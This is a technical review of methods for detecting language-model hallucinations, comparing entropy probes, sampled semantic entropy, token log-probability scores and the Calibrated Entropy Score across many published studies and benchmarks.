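For short answers, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, question set and layer. Probes on later layers usually did better. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) found the same pattern with agents, using both linear and nonlinear probes. For sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. Kossen and colleagues explain that the last layers help predict the next token, which in a full sentence often has more to do with wording than with the answer.

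These figures measure how well the probe tracks semantic entropy, so they aren't comparable to the AUROC values for detecting wrong answers. They are also lenient, because a probe that perfectly separated high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones would score 1 even if it ordered the questions within each group at random.

Probes for Llama 2 7B achieved one of the highest scores on BioASQ, and did very well even in early layers, where one wouldn't expect the hidden states to contain much information about the answer. This is because BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy since few different answers are possible. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the type of question. If 80% of the low-entropy questions and 10% of the high-entropy ones were yes-no questions, a detector that used only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.85.

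Kossen and colleagues identified this artifact. Other question sets may have subtler versions of it, since questions about obscure topics or exact dates could also be recognizable from their wording. They did not test a classifier that uses only the text of the question, which would be a useful baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a similar baseline on a related task. Its model reuses the same layers several times and writes out its reasoning before it answers. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. The hidden states added information, but more than half of the improvement over chance was available from the text. Only 45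 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, so both figures are imprecise.

Better evidence that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty comes from a test that kept the wording of the questions the same. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions without the accompanying passages, then put a passage containing the answer in front of each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output was concentrated around 0.9 without the passages and fell when they were added, although its training data contained no passages.

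The output of a probe that only recognized types of question would not have changed this way. It might still have fallen merely because the prompt was longer or contained a passage of any kind. The experiment had no control with irrelevant passages to test this. The 26% accuracy is also odd, because the paper elsewhere gives 64.8% for the same model's short answers on TriviaQA. The passage experiment presumably used a different prompt or selection of questions.

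### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kossen and colleagues also tested accuracy probes, which have the same design but are trained on whether the model's answers were correct. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as the accuracy probes, even though they never use a reference answer. The average difference ranged from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probes to 2.0 against them, depending on the model and answer length.

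The entropy probes pulled ahead on unfamiliar questions. For this comparison, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the others. These are the average leads over accuracy probes, with their standard errors:

| Model | Answers | Lead in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
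| Llama 2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sentences | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Sentences | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The difference was particularly large on BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues consider this the more realistic test because a user's questions rarely match the training data exactly.

They offer two explanations. Accuracy probes may learn features that only work in one dataset, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Semantic entropy may also be easier to find in the hidden states, because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. They support the second explanation by noting that probes predict the entropy labels with a higher AUROC than the correctness labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the entropy threshold is chosen to produce two compact groups, which probably leaves fewer borderline cases, and correctness has no threshold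 that can be chosen this way. The yes-no artifact shows that entropy probes can also learn features of a dataset.

### The gap to sampled semantic entropy

In the original experiments, the probes detected fewer errors than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Kossen and colleagues show this gap only in bar charts, without giving its size, but two later studies from Oxford measured it on newer models. Both studies probed the last token of the prompt.

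*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained each probe on about 700 questions, and computed semantic entropy from ten samples. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models in the same size range, with 4,000 training questions and 32 samples. The table gives mean AUROC values for detecting wrong answers when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. MedicalQA contains medical exam questions and MMLU contains academic questions, both used here without their multiple-choice options.

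| Question set | Models | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

Replacing the samples with a probe therefore lowered the average score by between 0.035 and 0.092, but the drop varied widely. In the seven-model study, the probe for Qwen3 4B nearly matched sampling on TriviaQA (0.783 against 0.786), while the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was far behind (0.744 against 0.851).

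The loss on TriviaQA was smaller in the study with nearly six times as much training data. Kossen and colleagues expected larger training sets to narrow the gap, and such sets are easy to build because the questions need no labels. The two studies also used different models and numbers of samples, so this is only weak evidence that more training data helps.

The accuracy probes did better here than in the original experiments, beating the entropy probes in four of the five rows. On MMLU they also beat sampled semantic entropy. One likely reason is that accuracy probes can also learn to recognize errors that a model repeats across samples. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found that many questions had zero semantic entropy, including some the model answered incorrectly. The accuracy probe often assigned a higher risk to those than to the ones it answered correctly.

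The two probes use the same forward pass, so a system can use both. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined the probes' scores with logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.82, about the same as with ten samples. It was 0.73 on BioASQ and 0.66 on MedicalQA, still below sampling. The combination needs correctness labels, and not needing them is one of the entropy probe's main advantages. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of one or two points are unreliable.

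They also tested whether a system could keep its error rate below a target by declining to answer some questions. For targets from 5% to 30%, they tuned the threshold for declining on separate questions and measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. On TriviaQA the average miss was 8 percentage points for both the entropy probe and sampled semantic entropy. On BioASQ it was 19 points for the probe and 11 for sampling, so a probe with a respectable AUROC can still miss a target error rate by a wide margin.

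### Later tests under distribution shift

The comparisons in the table used familiar questions, so they don't test the main advantage of entropy probes. Other work confirms that probes trained on correctness can perform much worse on unfamiliar questions, though the loss varies. In *TriLens* (2026), the mean AUROC of SAPLMA, one such probe, fell from 0.778 to 0.678 when the training and test benchmarks differed. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) measured an average loss of 0.299 for hidden-state probes.

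Semantic entropy may not be the best alternative target for a probe, however. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning, and turned the groups into a multiple-choice question, adding the option "None of the above". Their score is the probability that the model then gives to the option containing its greedy answer. They trained a probe for Qwen2.5-32B to predict this score without splitting it into high and low. The probe did about as well as an accuracy probe on familiar questions, and substantially better than both accuracy and entropy probes on unfamiliar ones. Like the entropy probe, it needs no correctness labels.

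The comparison favours their probe in one respect because it uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. A probe that outputs the probability of high entropy can rank questions well and still get a bad Brier score, because high entropy and a wrong answer are different events.

Results also vary a lot between models. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), by Li, Fang and colleagues, includes what they describe as a probe trained to approximate semantic entropy. When the training and test questions came from the same datasets, the probe's average AUROC on question answering was 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 for Qwen3 8B. Semantic entropy computed from five samples scored 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. The probe's large lead on Llama is surprising because the probe is meant to imitate semantic entropy. It also differs from the results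 of the two Oxford studies, in which sampling did better on average.

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, moved from questions to computer code. They trained entropy probes for three small models, grouping sampled programs by behavior instead of entailment. The correlation between the probes' scores and whether the code passed its tests ranged from −0.196 to −0.475, which they describe as weak. This result may be better than it sounds. If half of the programs were correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs followed bell curves of equal width, these correlations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.78, similar to the results for questions.

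Rakasi and colleagues then had the models rewrite any program with a high score. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this lowered the share of correct solutions in every configuration, by 3 to 10 percentage points. The rewriting used random sampling, so it sometimes replaced a correct greedy solution with a wrong one. The reported changes correspond to one to three problems out of 31, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result illustrates that a score can help predict errors without being good enough to trigger automatic correction.

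### Semantic Self-Distillation

An entropy probe reduces everything about the possible answers to one number. Phillips, Wu and colleagues instead trained a small network, the student, to predict the whole distribution of answer meanings from the prompt. They call the method Semantic Self-Distillation:

1. For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model generates 32 answers at temperature 1.
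2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, which the program compresses to 16 numbers.
3. The program stores the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt, from a single layer.
4. The student learns to map $h$ to a probability distribution that makes the 32 answer vectors as likely as possible.

The distribution is a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped components. Each component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$ in every direction, all of which the student computes from the hidden state:

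$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \sigma_k^2(h)\right)$$

For a question like the one about sotorasib, an ideal student would predict one component around G12C and another around G12D. The uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of order 2:

$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z \mid h)^2 \, dz$$

The integral is large when the distribution is concentrated and small when it is spread out. If a single narrow peak splits into two equal ones that are far apart, $H_2$ rises by ln 2, or 0.69, as ordinary entropy would. Phillips, Wu and colleagues chose this version because it has an exact formula for such mixtures, so the score needs no sampling. It also needs no entailment model or clustering of the answers.

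The drawback is that meaning now depends on a general embedding model. Hoche and colleagues found that such models can place contradictory answers very close together, so the two peaks for G12C and G12D might in practice merge into one.

The student detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU. The much simpler entropy probe scored 0.759 and 0.628 on the same questions. Phillips, Wu and colleagues compare the student mainly with its teacher, the spread of the 32 sampled vectors, which scored 0.699 and 0.647. On TriviaQA the student scored higher than the teacher for four of the seven models. The researchers attribute this partly to smoothing. When all 32 answers agree, the teacher's score is zero, but the student can still give a higher score to a question whose hidden state resembles those of uncertain questions. Entropy probes should benefit from smoothing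 in the same way.

The student matches only a weakened version of the sampling method, because the teacher compresses the vectors to 16 numbers, which discards some differences in meaning. With 128 numbers, the teacher's AUROC on TriviaQA rose to 0.757, but the student's stayed at about 0.70 because the larger distribution was harder to learn from 4,000 questions.

How closely it tracks even that version varies by model. Phillips, Wu and colleagues report the rank correlation between the student's entropy and the teacher's spread for three of the models. Averaged over 16 configurations, it was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Students that tracked the teacher better also tended to detect errors better. Making the student larger hardly helped, which suggests that the limit is the hidden state or the amount of training data. Using hidden states from three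 layers instead of one raised the average AUROC by 0.014 for Llama and 0.018 for Ministral, but lowered it by 0.032 for Qwen.

The predicted distribution can also score a particular answer by how probable it makes that answer's vector. This score distinguished the model's answer to a question from its answer to a random other question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. For distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.62. When the student had to pick among the four original options of an MMLU question, it chose correctly 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The student seems to predict roughly what kind of answer is coming, but not much about which of several similar answers it will be, and detecting confabulations depends on that finer distinction.

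Students tested on a new dataset do only slightly worse than students trained on that dataset. Training on MMLU instead of TriviaQA lowered AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.04 on average, and the drop in the other direction was 0.05. Across the three models tested, the transferred students' AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72 on TriviaQA but only 0.57 to 0.60 on MMLU.

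## What each method assumes about the model

Every method described so far relies on assumptions about the model and the access its provider gives. The table lists the main ones for methods that sample several answers, scores computed from the token probabilities of one answer, and probes that predict semantic entropy from a hidden state.

| Assumption about | Sampling | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
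|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider returns text and allows repeated random draws | The provider returns log-probabilities | The user can read the network's activations, which normally requires the weights |
| Ignorance | A model that lacks the answer gives answers with different meanings | A model that lacks the answer gives its chosen tokens low probability | The hidden state reflects how much the sampled answers would differ |
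| Wording | The judge recognizes answers that mean the same | Wording varies little, or the score can discount it | The judge grouped the training answers correctly |
| New questions | None, as most versions need no training | None for most scores | New questions resemble the training questions |
| Reasoning | Each sample has its own chain of reasoning | The answer's tokens still reflect doubts from earlier in the chain | The hidden state still reflects where other chains would have ended |
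| Long answers | The program can test one claim at a time | The program can find the tokens that state a fact | The probe works at every position |

### Access to log-probabilities and weights

Discrete semantic entropy needs only text, so it works with any service that answers the same question repeatedly. Token scores need the log-probability of each token in the answer, and many also need the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. Probes are mostly limited to developers and people who run models with public weights. Anyone who runs such a model can use all three methods.

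Token log-probabilities have become harder to get from commercial models. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, could still get the 20 most likely tokens at each position from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives the same limit for older Gemini models. But according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. The November entry for GPT-6.2 lists no change, so the restriction probably still applies.

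Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from its Gemini 3 models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the API had begun to reject requests that used to work. In another thread there, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user asked whether this was a bug, and someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that it is intended for all Gemini 3 models. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities.

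At OpenAI, the restriction is closely tied to reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Some later models let users switch reasoning off. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 that way, and one in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4. Users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning, shut down on January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page. The entropy production rate, which Moslonka and colleagues designed for commercial services, will soon be usable with few OpenAI models.

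GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either. Users can still sample answers at the fixed setting, but they can't request a greedy or low-temperature answer.

### How a truncated list lowers the entropy

When a provider returns log-probabilities, it usually lists no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The entropy production rate leaves out the remaining tokens, first-token confidence rescales the listed probabilities to sum to one, and Toney-Wails and Wails treat all the unlisted tokens as one extra outcome.

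Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. A list of 20 covers a total probability of 0.69.

| Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All 51 tokens | 2.65 |
| Unlisted tokens left out | 1.22 |
| Listed probabilities rescaled | 1.40 |
| Unlisted tokens as one outcome | 1.58 |

These shortcuts never overestimate the entropy, and their error is largest when a lot of probability lies outside the list. This error can reverse the ranking of two positions. For example, a position with five equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1.61 nats, which the list captures in full. All three calculations would rate it as more uncertain than the position in the table, although its true entropy is more than a nat lower.

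The bias seems to do little harm in practice, judging by tests of the entropy production rate. The negative log-likelihood avoids this bias because it uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. First-token confidence uses 100 tokens, so a list of 20 gives only an approximation.

### Variation as a sign of ignorance

Semantic entropy, token scores and entropy probes all assume that a model's probabilities spread out when it lacks the information to answer, though probes trained on correctness labels don't need this assumption. Pre-training gives some reason to expect this spread, because it trains the model to predict text under the logarithmic score, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the model lacks the information to determine which of two proteins a drug targets, it minimizes its expected penalty by dividing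 the probability between them.

Later training weakens this argument. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a grader prefers, so a model maximizes its average reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected score. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

The consequences depend on whether this sharpening is uniform across questions. Suppose later training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.25. A model that gave two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 now gives them 0.84 and 0.16. If this happens equally on all questions with two possible answers, a token score based on the top answer's probability still ranks the questions in the same order. Sampling loses information, because the chance that ten samples all agree rises from 0.6% to 16%, and every question whose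 samples all agree gets the same score of zero. A higher sampling temperature would undo the change. But if training sharpens some questions much more than others, the ranking itself changes, which can harm both kinds of score, and no single temperature would repair it.

Toney-Wails and Wails give an example of probabilities that fail to spread across the possible answers. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to simulate random events, with five samples per prompt. Both models answered "heads" on every coin flip, with an average probability of about 1. GPT-4.1 rolled a 4 every time, with an average probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. Its choices of bingo balls were much more varied. The study didn't compare the models with their versions before instruction tuning, so the results don't show what caused the narrow distributions. The prompts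 also test randomness rather than ignorance, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on one side of a coin might do the same when it guesses a fact.

There is more direct evidence that training affects semantic entropy. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. They then trained three instruction-tuned models to vary their answers. One method used several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question as training targets. The other, direct preference optimization, trained the model to prefer a varied list of equivalent answers to a repetitive one. These are the mean AUROC values for semantic entropy over the three models and three question sets:

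| Training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.712 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Varied answers as targets | 0.749 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 |
| Both diversity methods | 0.761 |

The training examples varied only in wording, but Li and colleagues report that the models' answers also became less consistent in meaning, mainly when the answers were wrong. This suggests that models are uncertain about some of the errors they repeat, and that different training can reveal this uncertainty. But ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the total gain, so diversity explains only part of it. Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so the AUROC values may not cover the same errors.

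The G-NLL experiment by Aichberger and colleagues is the closest thing to a comparison of token scores before and after instruction tuning. On full sentences, G-NLL did better than discrete semantic entropy for the pre-trained models but slightly worse for the instruction-tuned ones. Uniform sharpening should have harmed sampling more than token scores, which is the opposite of this result. But each group had only three models, and the two groups may have made different errors, so the experiment is not enough to conclude that instruction tuning generally damages token scores and spares semantic entropy.

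### Answers after a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons first, the final answer depends on the chain of reasoning $r$ as well as the question $x$. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the question is a sum over all possible chains:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) aims to estimate the probability of an answer summed over all the reasoning chains that could lead to it. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) points out that the number of chains grows exponentially with their length, so computing the sum exactly is infeasible. A score on the final answer's tokens uses only $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the one chain $r$ that the model wrote.

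Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains about sotorasib conclude that the target is G12C, and 40% conclude that it is G12D. Once a chain reaches a conclusion, the model gives that conclusion as its answer with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. On an easier question, every chain reaches the same conclusion.

| | Sotorasib | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer, given its chain | 0.99 | 0.99 |
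| Entropy at the final answer | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Overall probabilities of the two answers | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The score on the final answer is the same for both questions. Ten complete chains would typically split about six to four on sotorasib, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.67. The program has to resample the whole chain because ten new answers after the same chain would nearly always agree.

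With $R$ as the chain and $A$ as the answer, the entropy has two parts:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A; R)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the chain is written. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which chain the model writes. For sotorasib, the two parts are 0.056 and 0.618, which add up to 0.674. A score on the final answer can estimate only the first part.

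Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of right and wrong answers and 0 for a random one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems:

| Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
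|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy of the answer | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Average NLL of ten answers | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.036 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Agreement here is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. It was the weakest of the three scores without reasoning and by far the best with reasoning. The average NLL did badly even though it also used ten samples, each with its own chain. It averages the model's confidence in each answer after its chain, which estimates $H(A \mid R)$, but it doesn't compare the answers with each other. So extra samples help only if their answers are compared. If every answer has a probability near 1 after its chain, weighting semantic entropy by those probabilities gives almost the same result as counting answers.

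To find out why token scores fail, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 answers to open-ended questions about images in which the reasoning already mentioned the final answer. They blanked out every mention and recomputed the answer's probability. The rejection ratio of that probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it to only 0.210. The model's confidence therefore seems to come largely from copying a conclusion already in its reasoning. On MathVista, random blanking did substantial harm, so the experiment is less informative there.

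Agreement does not always work well. On a set of pet photographs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, prompting the model to reason reduced the ratio for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264, though mean token entropy fell further, from 0.735 to 0.205. With the reasoning-trained version on a set of expert-level questions, the average NLL did better than agreement, at 0.556 to 0.455. Welch and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, but it should behave much like agreement for short answers that a program can match exactly.

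Text models show the same loss in token scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the prompt reduced average entropy over the options by 93% for a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The AUROC of that model's token probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70. For the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Accuracy also rose, so the remaining errors may have been harder to detect. With reasoning, the ordinary model got only about 27 of the 1,172 questions wrong, which makes its 0.77 imprecise. In the paper's tests with open-ended questions and summaries, methods based on consistency between samples held up better than those based on internal signals.

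Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy itself on 500 mathematics problems in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They sampled ten complete solutions per problem and clustered the final answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.852 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.793 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.782 and 0.689 for token entropy and 0.714 and 0.780 for perplexity. Both baselines used the most uncertain token anywhere in the solution, so they could reflect uncertainty in the middle of the reasoning that a score on the final answer would miss. Semantic entropy still did better, though its lead over perplexity on the larger model was only 0.013.

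Resampling takes much more computation for a reasoning model. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens each take 10,000 runs of the network, even if the answer is a single word. A probe would avoid the resampling, but one at the end of the answer reads a hidden state that the model computed after reaching its conclusion, so it may miss what a token score misses. A probe on the prompt has to predict the outcome of the reasoning before it begins.

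### Long answers

A single score can't locate the error in an answer that contains many claims, and it also works poorly as an overall warning. Ten biographies of the same person will almost certainly differ in some detail, so semantic entropy reaches its maximum whether or not the claims are true. Summed token scores grow with length, and averaging dilutes an error more in a long answer than in a single sentence. A method for long answers therefore has to score smaller units, such as the claims that Farquhar and colleagues extract from a paragraph.

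Obeso and colleagues scored entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers to factual prompts, and a Claude model with web search marked each entity as supported or not. The token scores for an entity were the highest token entropy and the highest perplexity of any token in it. For semantic entropy, they cut off the text just before the entity, sampled ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and clustered them with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They compared these scores with a linear probe that they had trained on labelled answers. The table gives AUROC values for LongFact, a set of factual prompts, for medical questions from HealthBench, and for short answers from TriviaQA:

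| Model and test set | Token entropy | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LongFact | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
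| Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 |

On long answers, sampling ten extra continuations per entity worked almost no better than the token scores, which require no extra generation. All three uncertainty scores had AUROCs well below the probe's. On LongFact, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the supported entities, the uncertainty scores caught 27% to 39% of the unsupported ones, and the probe caught 59% to 65%.

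One likely reason for the weak result is that a text can continue correctly in many ways. After "She studied at", a model might name either of two universities she attended. The continuations would then differ in meaning without any being false, and the token probabilities would also be low. Cutting continuations off at a fixed length may also produce fragments that don't entail each other. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues reduces both problems by asking a specific question about each claim. Obeso and colleagues did not test that procedure, so their result applies only to semantic entropy computed from continuations.

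The probe's lead is also weak evidence about entropy probes, because this probe was trained on labels for factual support instead of semantic entropy. Its training set contained about 25,000 answers, and the labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the correct entities.

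The high TriviaQA scores come from an unusually easy test. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. This excludes questions like the one about sotorasib, where a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes confabulates, so the AUROC values in those two rows can't be compared with results on the full question set.

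## Head-to-head tests of semantic entropy and its cheap substitutes

A single-generation score could replace semantic entropy in two senses. It could track semantic entropy, ranking questions in nearly the same order, or it could merely detect wrong answers equally well. A score that ranks questions in exactly the same order must have the same AUROC, but two scores can have the same AUROC and disagree about most questions. Suppose a model answers five questions and gets two of them wrong:

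| Answer | Semantic entropy | NLL of the greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| B, wrong | 0.33 | 1.80 |
| C, correct | 0 | 0.10 |
| D, correct | 0 | 0.90 |
| E, correct | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both columns have an AUROC of 0.83, since the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs. But a system that flags the two most uncertain answers would flag A and E using semantic entropy, and B and D using the NLL. Either way, it would catch one error and raise one false alarm. The rank correlation between the scores is only 0.05. A real model could produce these numbers. B and D would have a high NLL if the model can word the same answer in many ways, and A would have a high semantic entropy if the model has one likely answer and several unlikely alternatives.

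Most published comparisons report only AUROCs, which measure how well each method detects hallucinations, not how closely the cheap substitutes track semantic entropy. The average correlation of 0.67 for first-token confidence doesn't measure this either, because it is a correlation with agreement among samples.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues combine the mean and the maximum token entropy of an answer in their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES):

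1. Before scoring anything, the program collects the token entropies from several hundred of the model's answers. From these it builds a reference distribution function $\hat F_0(z)$, which is the share of the collected entropies that are no higher than $z$.
2. For a new answer, it computes the mean token entropy $\bar h$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$.
3. It looks up both values in the reference distribution and takes their geometric mean:

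$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h) \cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

The supervised version takes its reference answers only from those a judge marked as correct. The unsupervised version uses all the answers and needs no labels. The results below are for the unsupervised version because it did at least as well in the experiments.

In the earlier eleven-token sentence and two-token answer about sotorasib, the deciding token has a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99. If each token has a single alternative, the mean token entropies are 0.11 for the sentence and 0.37 for the answer, and the maximum is 0.69 in both. If 60% of the reference entropies are at or below 0.11, 80% at or below 0.37 and 90% at or below 0.69, the sentence has a CES of 0.73 and the answer 0.85. Including the maximum partly offsets the dilution of the mean in the longer sentence.

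Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates of a test based on CES fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies of an answer are independent draws from one distribution if the answer is correct and from another if it is hallucinated. With $m$ tokens, a vocabulary of $d$ tokens and a mean entropy of $\mu_0$ in correct answers, the rate of false alarms is at most

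$$\exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a value above $\mu_0$ that sets the threshold. The guarantee is very weak in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\mu$ set 0.1 above $\mu_0$, an answer would need about 17,500 tokens before the bound fell to 5%.

In a simulation, actual error rates fell faster than the bound, from 30% to 40% for answers of about ten tokens to below 0.1% for 1,000 tokens. But the simulation built each hallucinated answer by drawing tokens at random from a pool of hallucinated answers, so the signal was spread evenly over the text. A real answer of 1,000 tokens may contain one false date among fifty true statements, and more text would then make the error harder to find.

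They call the distribution of token entropies a "fingerprint" of hallucination because it differs between correct and hallucinated answers in more than its mean. After subtracting each group's mean, they still found a difference with a statistical test in all 80 combinations of model and question set. This doesn't establish that the distribution's shape helps detection. If token entropies followed an exponential distribution with a higher mean in hallucinated answers, the two groups would still differ after this subtraction, even though the mean would contain all the useful information. In the experiments, the median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for mean token entropy.

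### Ten models and eight question sets

The experiments covered six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered questions from the eight sets, with 500 questions from most sets. The sets included trivia, biomedical questions, questions about a supplied passage and math word problems. For the sampling methods, Villani and colleagues drew ten more answers per question at temperature 1.

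CES had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations, but the difference was not statistically significant after a Holm correction, which raises the standard of evidence when a study makes many comparisons. The uncorrected p-value was 0.018, which would have been significant if CES had been compared only with semantic entropy. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, but the result is good evidence that CES was no worse than semantic entropy on these questions, while using one generation instead of ten. Against discrete semantic entropy, the p-value was 0.59.

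Plain perplexity did almost as well as CES. It beat semantic entropy in 25 of the 32 combinations with OpenAI models, but in only 27 of the 48 with open models. The most one-sided results are for GPT-4o-mini, where perplexity had the higher AUROC on all eight question sets:

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Perplexity | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
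| CoQA | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| DROP | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
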